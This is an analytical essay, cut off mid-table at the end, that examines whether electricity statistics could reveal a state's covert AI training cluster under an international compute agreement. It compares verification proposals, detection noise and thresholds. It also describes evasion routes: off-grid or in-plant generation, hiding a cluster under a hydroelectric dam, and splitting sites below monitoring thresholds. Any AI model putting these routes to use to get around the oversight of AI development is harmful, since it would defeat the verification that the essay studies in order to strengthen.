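# Can a State Hide an AI Cluster's Electricity Demand by Spreading It Across Regional Grids?

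## The size of a hidden cluster's load and how electricity demand is counted

An international agreement on artificial intelligence could limit how much computing power anyone may use to train AI models. Training uses specialized chips in data centers that need electricity, and most governments publish figures on national and regional electricity use. A state that broke the agreement by running a covert cluster (undeclared AI chips at one or more sites) would therefore increase its electricity use. A verifier, meaning another state or an international body that checks compliance, might see the increase in the published figures if the load is large enough and the figures are exact enough. The state might divide the chips among several regions so that each regional figure rises by less.

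No such agreement exists yet, but there are drafts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Five include some monitoring of power consumption, and four set numerical limits. Some limits cap the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in one training run, and others cap the speed of a group of chips in operations per second. The strictest proposal bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and starts monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips that the field uses as a standard measure of computing capacity. The two most permissive allow runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP and cap speed at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so those speed caps are equivalent to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

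The reference case is a cluster that draws 300 megawatts (MW), or about 230,000 H100s using the conversion explained below. It would break all of these limits. If the chips sustained 40% of their peak speed, which is a plausible guess, the cluster would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 30 hours and 10²⁷ in about four months.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that some governments would see a strategic benefit in cheating. More computing tends to produce more capable systems, so a state that exceeds the cap while others obey it gains a lead. It would first need the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, link 15.7 million of them to a known owner, and think that further tracing would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden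 cluster, well above 230,000 chips.

### From chips to megawatts

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip, a figure they take from the datasheet for Nvidia's H100 server. The chip itself uses at most 0.7 kW of this, and the server's ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards use the rest. The electricity meter at the fence also measures the power used by the building around the server, which the datasheet leaves out.

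Engineers express the building's share as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the power a data center uses to the power its computing equipment uses. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, gives a typical PUE of about 1.3. Epoch AI estimates a whole facility's power in one step by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 2.5. This gives 1.75 kW per H100 and 175 MW for 100,000 of them, a third more than the datasheet figure.

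But these are ratings, and equipment seldom runs at its rating. The Uptime Institute, a data-center industry body, thinks that average utilization of AI clusters is nearer 70% than 100%, even in training. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) describes a test in which eight advanced GPUs (the type of chip to which the H100 belongs) trained a large model for eight hours, with a median draw of 7.92 kW, or just under 1 kW per GPU. Adding 30 to 40% for the building brings this to 1.3 to 1.4 kW per GPU. The 130 MW figure for 100,000 H100s leaves out cooling but assumes that servers run at full power, and the two errors roughly cancel. The figure is therefore too low for the capacity a site needs, but about right for average draw with cooling included, which is what ends up in yearly electricity statistics.

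Not every cluster would consist of H100s, so analysts convert other chips to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak performance of one H100, but the power needed per H100e varies widely. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the capacity of Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100e. The site has about 946 MW of computing equipment, or 0.63 kW per H100e before cooling. In Inner Mongolia, Huawei uses its own Ascend chips and gets 81,000 H100e from 170 MW, or 2.1 kW per H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). A state that must rely on chips like these needs more than three times as much electricity for the same computing.

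| Basis | kW per H100e | H100e behind a 300 MW load |
|---|---|---|
| H100 server rating (Scher and Thiergart) | 1.3 | 230,000 |
| H100, whole facility at full power (Epoch AI) | 1.75 | 170,000 |
| Colossus 2, with a PUE of 1.4 (Epoch AI) | 0.9 | 340,000 |
| Huawei Horinger, with a PUE of 1.4 (Epoch AI) | 2.9 | 100,000 |

By the standards of late 2026, a 300 MW site is large but not extraordinary. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 MW of computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 and then OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, with about 824 MW. These are estimates, based largely on satellite images of cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They exclude power used for cooling, so the comparable figure for a covert cluster that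 draws 300 MW in total is 215 to 250 MW, between a fifth and a quarter of New Carlisle's. In Epoch AI's list of record holders, the top site had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and no site reached 300,000 until June 2025, so until then a single site with 230,000 H100s would have been the largest in the world.

### From megawatts to yearly energy

A megawatt measures the rate of energy use, while most national statistics report the total energy used over a month or a year. An AI cluster that trains models day and night is close to a continuous load, so 100 MW of demand over the 8,760 hours in a year comes to 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.876 terawatt-hours (TWh). The 300 MW cluster uses 2.63 TWh a year, somewhat under a third of the 9 TWh that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives for the city of Seattle. Idle time would lower this figure proportionally, though a state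 that has taken the risk of building a cluster has little reason to leave it idle.

### How fast the load shrinks

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a hidden cluster with the same computing power draws less electricity each year. Scher and Thiergart use an improvement of about 1.6 times a year, but other estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* (November 2026 version) gives roughly 40% a year for AI hardware, a figure from an October 2024 analysis. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers complete systems, which are closer to what a verifier cares about. It found that the efficiency of the leading machines improved 1.34 times a year between 2019 and 2025 (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). Nearly all of that improvement came from newer chips and very little from better cooling.

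After five years of efficiency improving 1.6 times a year, computing that needs 300 MW today would need 29 MW. It would need 56 MW at a rate of 1.4 and 69 MW at 1.34. The two lower rates rest on better evidence, and even they would reduce the load by a factor of four or five.

But a state can follow this curve only if it keeps getting new chips. If the agreement tracks all new production, the covert cluster will contain only the chips the state set aside at the start, and its efficiency won't improve. Not every supply of chips improves at the global rate, either. Epoch AI projects that Horinger's power per H100e will rise from 2.1 to about 2.5 kW by early 2028.

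Better training methods are harder to block, because they work on old chips too. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three every year. At that rate, after two years 33 MW would be enough to achieve what the 300 MW cluster does now, with no new hardware. An agreement that also restrained research might slow the trend. If the trend did not slow, electricity data that could expose a violation in the agreement's first year might no longer be able to by its third.

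### The electricity balance

Nobody reads a country's electricity demand off a single meter. Statisticians assemble it from the reports of many companies. Power plants meter what they send into the grid. Grid operators meter the flows on lines that cross a border. Utilities and retailers read their customers' meters and report sales, usually by broad class such as households, industry and commerce. Losses, the energy that wires and transformers give off as heat, have no meter of their own, so companies estimate them or statisticians infer them from the gap between what entered the network and what customers bought. A ministry or statistical office then sets the two sides of the account against each other:

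generation + imports = consumption + exports + losses

In practice, supply and use in the electricity balance never quite match, because meters are imprecise, utilities read them on different dates, and some small generators report late or never. Many statistical offices publish the gap as a separate line called the statistical difference, while others include it in losses.

A province has the same kind of balance, with flows to and from neighboring provinces counted as exports and imports. These flows cancel when statisticians add up the provinces, because one province's export is another's import, so national consumption is the sum of the provincial figures. Splitting a cluster can therefore help a state hide it only in the regional figures, since one 300 MW site and ten 30 MW sites both add 2.63 TWh a year to the national total.

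A hidden cluster's electricity use appears in different statistics depending on whether the utility reports it. Suppose an imaginary province generates 50 TWh a year and imports 5, while its utilities report sales of 49.6 TWh, exports of 2 and losses of 3. Supply totals 55 TWh and reported uses total 54.6, leaving a statistical difference of 0.4 TWh. A covert 100 MW site then starts up, and local power plants generate another 0.88 TWh a year to supply it. If the utility bills the site like any other customer and reports the sales, the statistical difference stays at 0.4 TWh and consumption rises by 1.8%, somewhere within industry or commerce. If the utility leaves the site out of its sales report, reported consumption stays the same and the statistical difference triples to 1.28 TWh. A verifier can therefore check both figures, and the statistical difference can be more informative because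 a jump in it has fewer innocent explanations than a jump in consumption.

In a third case, the site has its own undeclared power plant. This adds nothing to reported generation or reported sales, so the balance between them doesn't reveal the site's demand. Scher and Thiergart point out that some military reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, and they list both the grid and off-grid generation among the things to watch.

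Electricity statistics mostly have no separate line for data centers that a verifier could compare with the declared sites. The Congressional Research Service describes energy use in American data centers as poorly documented at national level, and recounts a government pilot survey that approached 50 facilities and got 9 replies. Independent estimates differ too much to fill the gap. Our World in Data compared two sets of figures for data-center electricity and found that cryptocurrency mining, which only one of them includes, explains almost two-thirds of the difference. Mining uses some 150 to 200 TWh a year, so the unexplained part must be around 75 to 100 TWh, roughly thirty times the yearly use of the covert cluster. A verifier therefore has to rely on total demand or on the broad customer classes.

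### Noise, false alarms and missed detections

To find a hidden load in total demand, the verifier has to know what the total would have been without it. The usual method is a statistical model that predicts demand from its past trend, the weather and economic activity. The difference between actual and predicted demand is the residual, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is the noise. A hidden load adds to the residual and stands out only if it is large compared with the noise.

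A household bill works the same way. Suppose a family suspects that a neighbor has plugged an old freezer, which uses 30 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, into a cellar socket that runs off their meter. Even after allowing for the season and for visitors, the family's guess at the monthly bill is typically off by 20 kWh in either direction. They decide to accuse the neighbor whenever the bill is more than 40 kWh above the guess. If the errors follow a bell curve, they will accuse an innocent neighbor in about 2% of months, which is a false alarm, and overlook a real freezer in 69% of months, which is a missed detection. If they lower the threshold to 20 kWh, they will miss the freezer in only 31% of months but accuse an innocent neighbor in 16%. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so the family can reduce both only by predicting its bill more accurately.

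The family can also wait and average over twelve months. If each month's error is independent of the last, the average error shrinks to about 6 kWh, and a freezer that uses 30 kWh a month becomes obvious. But if the family has misjudged how much its new heater uses, the same error recurs every month and averaging doesn't remove it. And if the freezer was already running when the family started keeping records, its use is already counted as normal, and the family won't find it this way.

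The cluster's load is 2.63 TWh a year, and the verifier can again raise the alarm at twice the noise, which keeps false alarms at about 2% a year. The chance of detection in a given year is then Φ(L/σ − 2), where L is the load, σ is the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The verifier detects the cluster 95% of the time if the noise is 0.72 TWh and about 50% of the time if it is 1.3 TWh. If the noise is 5 TWh, the chance falls to 7%, not much above the false-alarm rate.

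## The view that a large cluster's power use gives it away

Several people who write about AI agreements expect a large cluster's electricity use to expose it. Rahman (2026) states this most firmly in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, writing that frontier-scale data centers "cannot be hidden because their power consumption and physical footprints are too large", so grid monitoring and satellite images can track them. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has proposed an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

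Cankaya presents a more cautious version of this view in *Are you secretly training AI?*, a project for an AI governance course. Cankaya writes that large training sites have "unavoidable physical signatures", including power use. A state might mask any one signature, but Cankaya expects several together to reveal a large enough site. The project is theoretical and doesn't test this on data.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that outsiders can monitor large-scale computing more easily than data or algorithms because it takes so many physical resources. It also says that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade, or quadrupled every year. Chips have become only 1.3 to 1.6 times more efficient each year, so the power needed for a leading training run of a given length has grown by a factor of about 2.5 to 3 a year.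 This growth helps a verifier as long as a violator has to keep up with the frontier, but under a cap the violator only has to exceed the cap.

### What the agreement proposals would measure

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some way of finding hidden sites. All six use satellites, and five also use power monitoring.

One of the five is *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), which describes ten methods. It places energy monitoring among the five methods that need little or no access from the suspected state. The verifier would either obtain grid data by espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. It would then estimate how much computing a data center does from the energy that reaches it.

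The conversion is simple. An H100 that draws 1.3 kW and sustains 40% of its peak speed performs about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, which gives

1 GWh ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just over the strictest proposed cap on a training run. The 300 MW cluster uses 2,630 GWh in a year, enough for nearly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The amount of computation a cluster can get from its electricity depends heavily on its chips. One GWh gives about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the hardware at Colossus 2 but only 0.5 × 10²⁴ with Huawei's at Horinger, so power readings alone can't establish whether a cluster near a limit has exceeded it. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The 300 MW cluster would be a large violation, since even with Huawei's chips it could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, more than the most permissive proposals allow in a training run.

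Scher and Thiergart would use power data in two ways. Under "power grid analysis", intelligence agencies would watch the grid and off-grid generation for signs of undeclared data centers. Under "power accounting", inspectors at a declared data center would compare its actual power draw with what its declared chips should draw. A large excess would suggest that the building also contains undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that data centers drawing more than 1 MW, enough for about 1,000 H100s, might have to register even if they contain no AI chips. This register would also help with grid analysis, because a verifier could check large steady loads against it.

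Two other proposals contain less detail about measurement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists power consumption monitoring among the ways to locate existing chips, alongside supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. The agreement, MIRI's proposal for a halt, prohibits more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s draw about 21 kW, so power monitoring could hardly enforce that limit by itself.

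In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think that a state acting alone can learn the "broad shape" of another state's activities, such as investment in power infrastructure, but can't reliably learn what the other state's computers are doing.

The fifth proposal is *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025). In their comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten list it as including satellite, aerial and power monitoring, but they don't specify what it would measure.

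Five of the eight proposals support this view, but they are not independent of each other, because four of the five are linked by shared authors. Aaron Scher is an author of three, and Peter Barnett is an author of two, including the paper by Wasil and colleagues.

Koopmanschap and Barten also explain that an analyst would look in a utility's records for a load that is high and stays nearly flat through day and night, as a training cluster's does. Most commercial buildings use much less power at some hours than at others, but some factories and cryptocurrency mines have flat loads too.

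### Why there must be a gap somewhere

All of these proposals rely on the same reasoning. Computing needs energy, and a state can't change that by keeping the cluster secret. It can buy more efficient chips, but a given set of chips needs a roughly fixed amount of energy to do a given amount of work.

Someone also has to generate that energy at about the time the chips use it. Batteries can shift supply by a few hours, but a 300 MW load running all year needs an average of 300 MW of generation, plus line losses. So the state has to build power plants, run existing ones harder, import more electricity or take it from other users.

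Someone then has to record the extra generation. Power plants meter their output because they are paid for it, and grid operators have to constantly match supply to demand. Some people in the country will therefore know about an extra 300 MW on the grid, even if no ministry publishes the figure.

So a gap should appear somewhere. It is in consumption if the state reports the cluster's sales, and in the statistical difference if it reports only the generation. Two other cases move the gap out of the electricity balance:

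- If the state reports neither, the gap is in fuel. A coal plant would need roughly a million tonnes of coal a year to supply the cluster, and a mine, railway or port would probably have a record of it. A reactor would leave a much smaller trail.
- If the state takes the electricity from other users, total consumption doesn't change. The gap is then in whatever those users have stopped producing.

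Wasil and colleagues themselves list putting a data center inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. The public grid would never carry the data center's load. The plant would still use fuel to generate 300 MW that it didn't deliver to the grid, so a verifier who knew both its fuel use and its deliveries could notice the difference.

The physical part of this reasoning is sound, because a complete and accurate set of accounts would include the cluster's energy. But a verifier may be unable to detect the gap, either because they have no access to the account in which it appears or because that account is not accurate to within 2.63 TWh.

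### Three claims with different premises

People who say that power use gives a cluster away may mean that published totals reveal it, that private grid data reveal it, or that power data can confirm a suspicion raised by other evidence. These claims rest on different premises, so evidence for one may not support another.

| Claim | What has to be true | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals reveal the load | The load is large compared with the noise; the figures are honest and complete; no other use falls to make room | Wasil and colleagues, indirectly, through the precedent they cite |
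| Private grid data reveal the load | The verifier can get the data; the data cover the right places; the load looks different from other steady loads | Wasil and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart (grid analysis); Rahman, for frontier-scale sites |
| Power data confirm a suspicion | Another source has pointed to a site; the verifier can measure that site's power | Scher and colleagues; Harack and colleagues; Koopmanschap and Barten; Cankaya; Scher and Thiergart (power accounting) |

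Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested, from the mismatch, that the growth figures were exaggerated. Wasil and colleagues cite this precedent and think the same principle could expose unauthorized data centers. Such a comparison is attractive because it doesn't require spies or inspectors.

The economists, however, trusted the energy figures and used them to test GDP, while a verifier would have to trust the economic figures, use them to predict electricity demand, and treat unexplained demand as suspicious. The prediction would also have to be much more accurate than the comparison an economist needs to show that a growth figure is doubtful. In a country that uses 1,000 TWh a year, the covert cluster adds 0.26% to demand. To detect it 95% of the time at the alarm threshold used above, the verifier would need to keep noise to about 0.07%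 of demand.

Noise matters much less in private grid data, at least for a single site. A 300 MW load is a tiny part of a large country's demand but probably most of the power passing through its substation. A verifier with readings from that substation could notice the load without modeling the national economy.

The readings are difficult to get. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power monitoring requires the cooperation of utilities, which a state in breach of the agreement has every reason to prevent. Espionage and covert measuring devices don't need that cooperation, but their success depends on how good the verifier's intelligence service is, and there is little public information about that.

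Rahman's claim that frontier-scale sites can't be hidden also has weaker support than its wording suggests. He cites Epoch AI's catalog of frontier data centers, which covers sites with about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI found candidate sites through public sources and earlier research, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. This is good evidence that outsiders can find large data centers when the owners build them openly. It is much weaker evidence that outsiders could find one whose owner is trying to hide it, or that grid data would help. Rahman may still be right about a 300 MW site, since the cooling equipment alone would be hard to disguise, but such a site might be found mainly through satellite images rather than its power use.

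He also limits the claim to large sites. He writes that thermal and electrical methods would not detect a frontier-scale cluster if a developer split it into nodes below the regulator's monitoring threshold. In most of his scenarios, each node contains 16 H100e. He rates six countermeasures against this kind of evasion, which include a chip registry and whistleblower programs but not power monitoring.

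The 300 MW cluster would need about 14,000 nodes of that size. If a state instead split it among ten regions, each 30 MW site would have about 23,000 H100s, making it more than a thousand times larger than Rahman's nodes but well below the size of the largest data centers. His paper doesn't establish whether a verifier would find sites of this size, and other authors give different thresholds. Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centers may be effective if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter, which is about 65 MW of H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e, primarily by satellite, if nobody is concealing them. With active concealment, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. The undivided cluster is larger than all of these sizes, but each of the ten smaller sites falls between the 10,000 and 50,000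 chip thresholds.

The claim that power use can confirm an existing suspicion is the most modest of the three and the easiest to defend, because the verifier has far fewer places to check. Suppose a country has 2,000 sites with large steady loads, one of them a covert cluster, and a power test flags the cluster 90% of the time and any other site 5% of the time. If the verifier tests all 2,000, it should expect about 100 false alarms, and any flagged site has less than a 1% chance of being the cluster. If an informant has already narrowed the search to ten sites, including the right one, a site flagged by the same test has about a two-in-three chance of being the cluster.

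Power accounting at declared data centers is another case where inspectors already know where to look. It is inexact, because estimates for 100,000 H100s range from 130 MW for the servers to 175 MW for the whole building, and the difference could power the servers for about 35,000 more. Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by metering the servers and the cooling separately. Scher and Thiergart warn that comparing power use with declared chips is difficult where a site mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with other kinds.

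Koopmanschap and Barten give another reason to combine power data with satellite images, which is that either method may catch a site the other misses. For example, a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an abnormal amount of power. They call the two methods independent, and that seems roughly right for a given site. But their own analysis shows that both signals weaken as a site gets smaller. If a state divides one large site into ten, each has less visible cooling equipment and a smaller load at its substation, so both methods become less reliable at the same time.

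## The view that the load is lost in ordinary demand

Koopmanschap and Barten think the main threat to any agreement is that these signals weaken. They divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding chips that a state has already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and inspectors would have more of those buildings to check. If inspectors track every new chip, the search matters only at the start of the agreement, since no more chips can reach hidden sites after that.

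### A steady 10 MW among other steady loads

The main example for this view is a site with 10,000 H100e, which its proponents expect to draw about 10 MW day and night. (At 1.3 kW per chip it would draw 13 MW, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A utility would notice a 10 MW customer, but it may already have several. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines run around the clock. Large hospitals and university campuses can also have steady loads of this size.

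Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that there are 335 to 1,325 declared data centers above 10 MW worldwide (70% confidence interval). Pilz and Heim thought this was probably too low, partly because they were missing Chinese facilities. Dividing the 300 MW cluster into thirty 10 MW sites would add only 2 to 9% to that count. A 1 MW site resembles a large hotel or a cold-storage warehouse, and a 0.1 MW site is one of millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone.

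This argument differs from the one about noise in national totals. Here the concern is that a verifier might be unable to pick out the cluster even with the utility's records for each customer. If this is right, access to private grid data would help less than supporters of grid monitoring hope.

The argument is much weaker for large sites, though. Few customers in any country draw 300 MW continuously, and a verifier could probably name most of them. Factories with steady demand also resemble an AI cluster only in their electricity use. A paper mill, for example, takes in wood and sends out paper. A verifier could therefore use power data to list steady loads, then cross off every factory whose output it can confirm. At 10 MW this might mean hundreds or thousands of checks, using satellite images, trade records or inspectors.

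Declared data centers are harder to rule out as sites for a hidden cluster because they are supposed to do computing. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it. A state could therefore put undeclared chips in a known building, where only an inspection or power accounting would expose them.

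### How firm the 10,000 and 100,000 figures are

The limit of about 10,000 H100e for unconcealed sites comes from satellite images rather than electricity data, and it depends on how the site is cooled. A 10 MW site uses cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. Its building may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

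The direct evidence comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their figure rests on this single open study. They think it shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but doesn't establish the smallest site a verifier could find. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that public researchers don't know about.

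But the study could also make a verifier's task look too easy, because recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, says its American catalog misses some sites that no news story, rumor or database mentions, and many below 100 MW that "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". That threshold is ten times the size at which Clymer's program began to work, and most American owners have little reason to hide their sites. If the 300 MW cluster were split into four sites of 75 MW, each would fall below the threshold. A verifier could run a program like Clymer's on images of an entire country, but its usefulness would then also depend on how many ordinary buildings it flags by mistake, which the detection rate doesn't measure.

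The 10,000 H100e limit will also change as chips improve. The amount of cooling equipment a site needs depends on how much heat it produces, and nearly all the power a chip uses becomes heat, so the underlying limit is about 10 MW of power. A 10 MW site can hold roughly 8,000 H100s. With the hardware at Colossus 2 it can hold 11,000 H100e, but with Huawei's chips at Horinger only about 3,400 H100e. If efficiency keeps improving by 1.34 times a year, the rate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the computing that fits below the limit will double about every two and a half years.

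There is much less evidence for the other range, the 10,000 to 100,000 H100e that a state might conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that concealment weakens every detection method, though they still think a site with 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide. They say that active concealment is under-investigated and that the uncertainty about it is large. "Cannot be ruled out" is also a weak claim, because it is compatible with either a 10% or a 90% chance of detection, and the difference would matter a great deal to a state deciding whether to cheat.

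They call concealment from power monitoring "relatively straightforward at any scale", because a state can generate electricity off the grid. They add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power plants may make off-grid generation look normal. The claim is plausible at 10 MW, which a few gas engines can supply. It is doubtful at 300 MW, because the state would need a full-size power station with its own fuel supply, and satellites can see power stations.

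### Plan A and the stock of diverted chips

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, considers how many chips a state could hide. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown". Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, wants AI companies to be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers learned in training.

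The plan estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carried out the plan's policies competently. The median is about 1.5 million H100e. The branch of the scenario that follows a covert Chinese project assumes a smaller cluster of about 500,000 H100e, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. If the deal began with that world stock, the interval would run from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

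A stock of untracked chips on this scale is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, more than the scenario's covert project has. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 of them. A stock of 660,000 H100s would draw about 860 MW. The smuggling doesn't show that electricity data would have missed the chips, because it broke American export controls, and the buyers had no Chinese limit on computing to hide from.

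How many megawatts the plan's chips would need depends on which chips China would divert. Colossus 2 needs about 0.9 kW per H100e, including cooling. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.34 a year, chips two years newer, from about 2028, would need 0.5 kW. Older or less efficient chips would need more.

| Size of covert cluster | 2028 chips (0.5 kW) | Colossus 2 hardware (0.9 kW) | H100 (1.3 kW) | Huawei Horinger hardware (2.9 kW) |
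|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e (0.1% of the world) | 100 MW | 180 MW | 260 MW | 580 MW |
| 500,000 H100e (covert project in the scenario) | 250 MW | 450 MW | 650 MW | 1,450 MW |
| 1.5 million H100e (median) | 750 MW | 1,350 MW | 1,950 MW | 4,350 MW |
| 2.8 million H100e (1.4% of the world) | 1,400 MW | 2,500 MW | 3,600 MW | 8,100 MW |

The 300 MW reference cluster is near the low end of what the AI Futures Project thinks possible. Even with 2028 chips, the median cluster would use 6.6 TWh a year, two and a half times as much as the reference cluster. With hardware like Horinger's, it would use 38 TWh. Because the type of chip changes the load almost sixfold, a verifier has good reason to find out what kinds of chips are missing as well as how many.

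In the scenario, China builds its covert project under a hydroelectric dam. The dam then delivers less to the grid than its river should allow, but the shortfall may be hard to see. A 250 MW cluster uses 2.2 TWh a year. That is 11% of the output of a dam that generates 20 TWh a year, but only about 2% for a giant dam that generates 100 TWh, and a slightly dry year could easily account for a 2% drop.

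The plan's estimate also sets a high bar for detection. A jump in a province's electricity use would rarely be *unambiguous* evidence, so China could stay within the estimate while American analysts had strong suspicions. The estimate covers only the diversion of chips, not the chance that someone later finds the cluster. The plan rates discovery of a cluster with 500,000 H100e as very likely, but it expresses more confidence that no covert project would remain by 2040. That greater confidence is based on better technology, such as lie detectors and ways of monitoring AI without exposing private data, not on grid data.

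They give the covert project a less than 10% chance of success, according to a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog. To succeed, the project must both stay undetected and progress fast enough, so the figure doesn't imply a 90% chance of detection. If the project had a 50% chance of staying hidden and a 15% chance of being fast enough, for example, its chance of success would be 7.5%. They expect slow progress because they think computing power largely determines how fast AI research goes, and 500,000 H100e is 0.25% of the world's stock.

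The reader objects that China might gain from cheating even if its covert project never wins, because the deal slows American progress. That seems to be a reason for China to sign, but it is less clear that a covert cluster would add much to the gain if it is too slow to matter. The same cluster would be more valuable under an agreement that stopped the growth of computing, since it would then be larger relative to what everyone else had.

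Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they say they remain substantially uncertain. The range of 0.1 to 1.4% is therefore best read as a considered guess that assumes American policies work. If those policies worked badly, the upper end could be too low.

Plan A also makes electricity monitoring harder than a strict cap would, because it lets the world's declared computing keep growing. At 0.5 to 0.9 kW per H100e, 200 million H100e would draw 100 to 180 GW. If a state hosted a fifth of this, its declared data centers would draw at least 20 GW, and a covert cluster of 250 MW would add about 1%. To find the cluster by subtracting the declared sites' consumption from national demand, the verifier would have to know that consumption to well within 1%. The verifier could get that accuracy from meters at every declared site, but not from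 estimates based on satellite images.

### Where the two views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

- How large is the load compared with the noise? To detect Plan A's median cluster (with 2028 chips) 95% of the time, the verifier can tolerate noise of 1.8 TWh a year, compared with 0.72 TWh for the 300 MW cluster. Whether national demand is that predictable depends on the size of the country, its weather and its economy.
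- Can the verifier trust the figures? The state that hides the cluster usually compiles the statistics too. Even honest figures may come out late, or change in later revisions by more than the cluster uses.
- How much does splitting help? The national total rises by the same amount either way, so splitting helps a state only if the verifier had a better chance with the regional figures.
- What does splitting cost? Sites joined by slow links lose some useful computing, and the loss may be greater if a state divides its chips into nodes small enough to escape reporting thresholds. If training efficiency fell to 80%, the state would need 375 MW to match 300 MW at one site, and the national total would rise accordingly. But a state with a fixed stock of diverted chips can't add more, so it would lose computing and its electricity use would stay about the same.
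- Can the verifier get finer data, and would they identify the cluster? Even if the verifier obtains a utility's records, a 10 MW load has many lookalikes there and a 75 MW load far fewer, so the value of the records depends on how finely the state has divided the cluster.

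## The load compared with yearly swings and weather, country by country

The United States is a convenient first case because the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, publishes electricity sales for every year, month and state. EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 4,058 TWh for American sales in 2025. The 300 MW cluster's 2.63 TWh a year would be 0.065% of that. Whether a verifier could notice such a small share depends on how far demand usually departs from its trend.

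### Measuring the yearly deviation

The simplest way to estimate this is to fit a straight line to ten years of sales and measure how far each year's sales are from it. For American sales, the line rises by 30 TWh a year.

| Year | Sales (TWh) | Trend line (TWh) | Deviation (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3,762 | 3,717 | +46 |
| 2017 | 3,723 | 3,747 | −23 |
| 2018 | 3,859 | 3,777 | +83 |
| 2019 | 3,811 | 3,807 | +5 |
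| 2020 | 3,718 | 3,836 | −119 |
| 2021 | 3,806 | 3,866 | −61 |
| 2022 | 3,927 | 3,896 | +31 |
| 2023 | 3,874 | 3,926 | −52 |
| 2024 | 3,975 | 3,956 | +19 |
| 2025 | 4,058 | 3,986 | +72 |

The typical deviation is then

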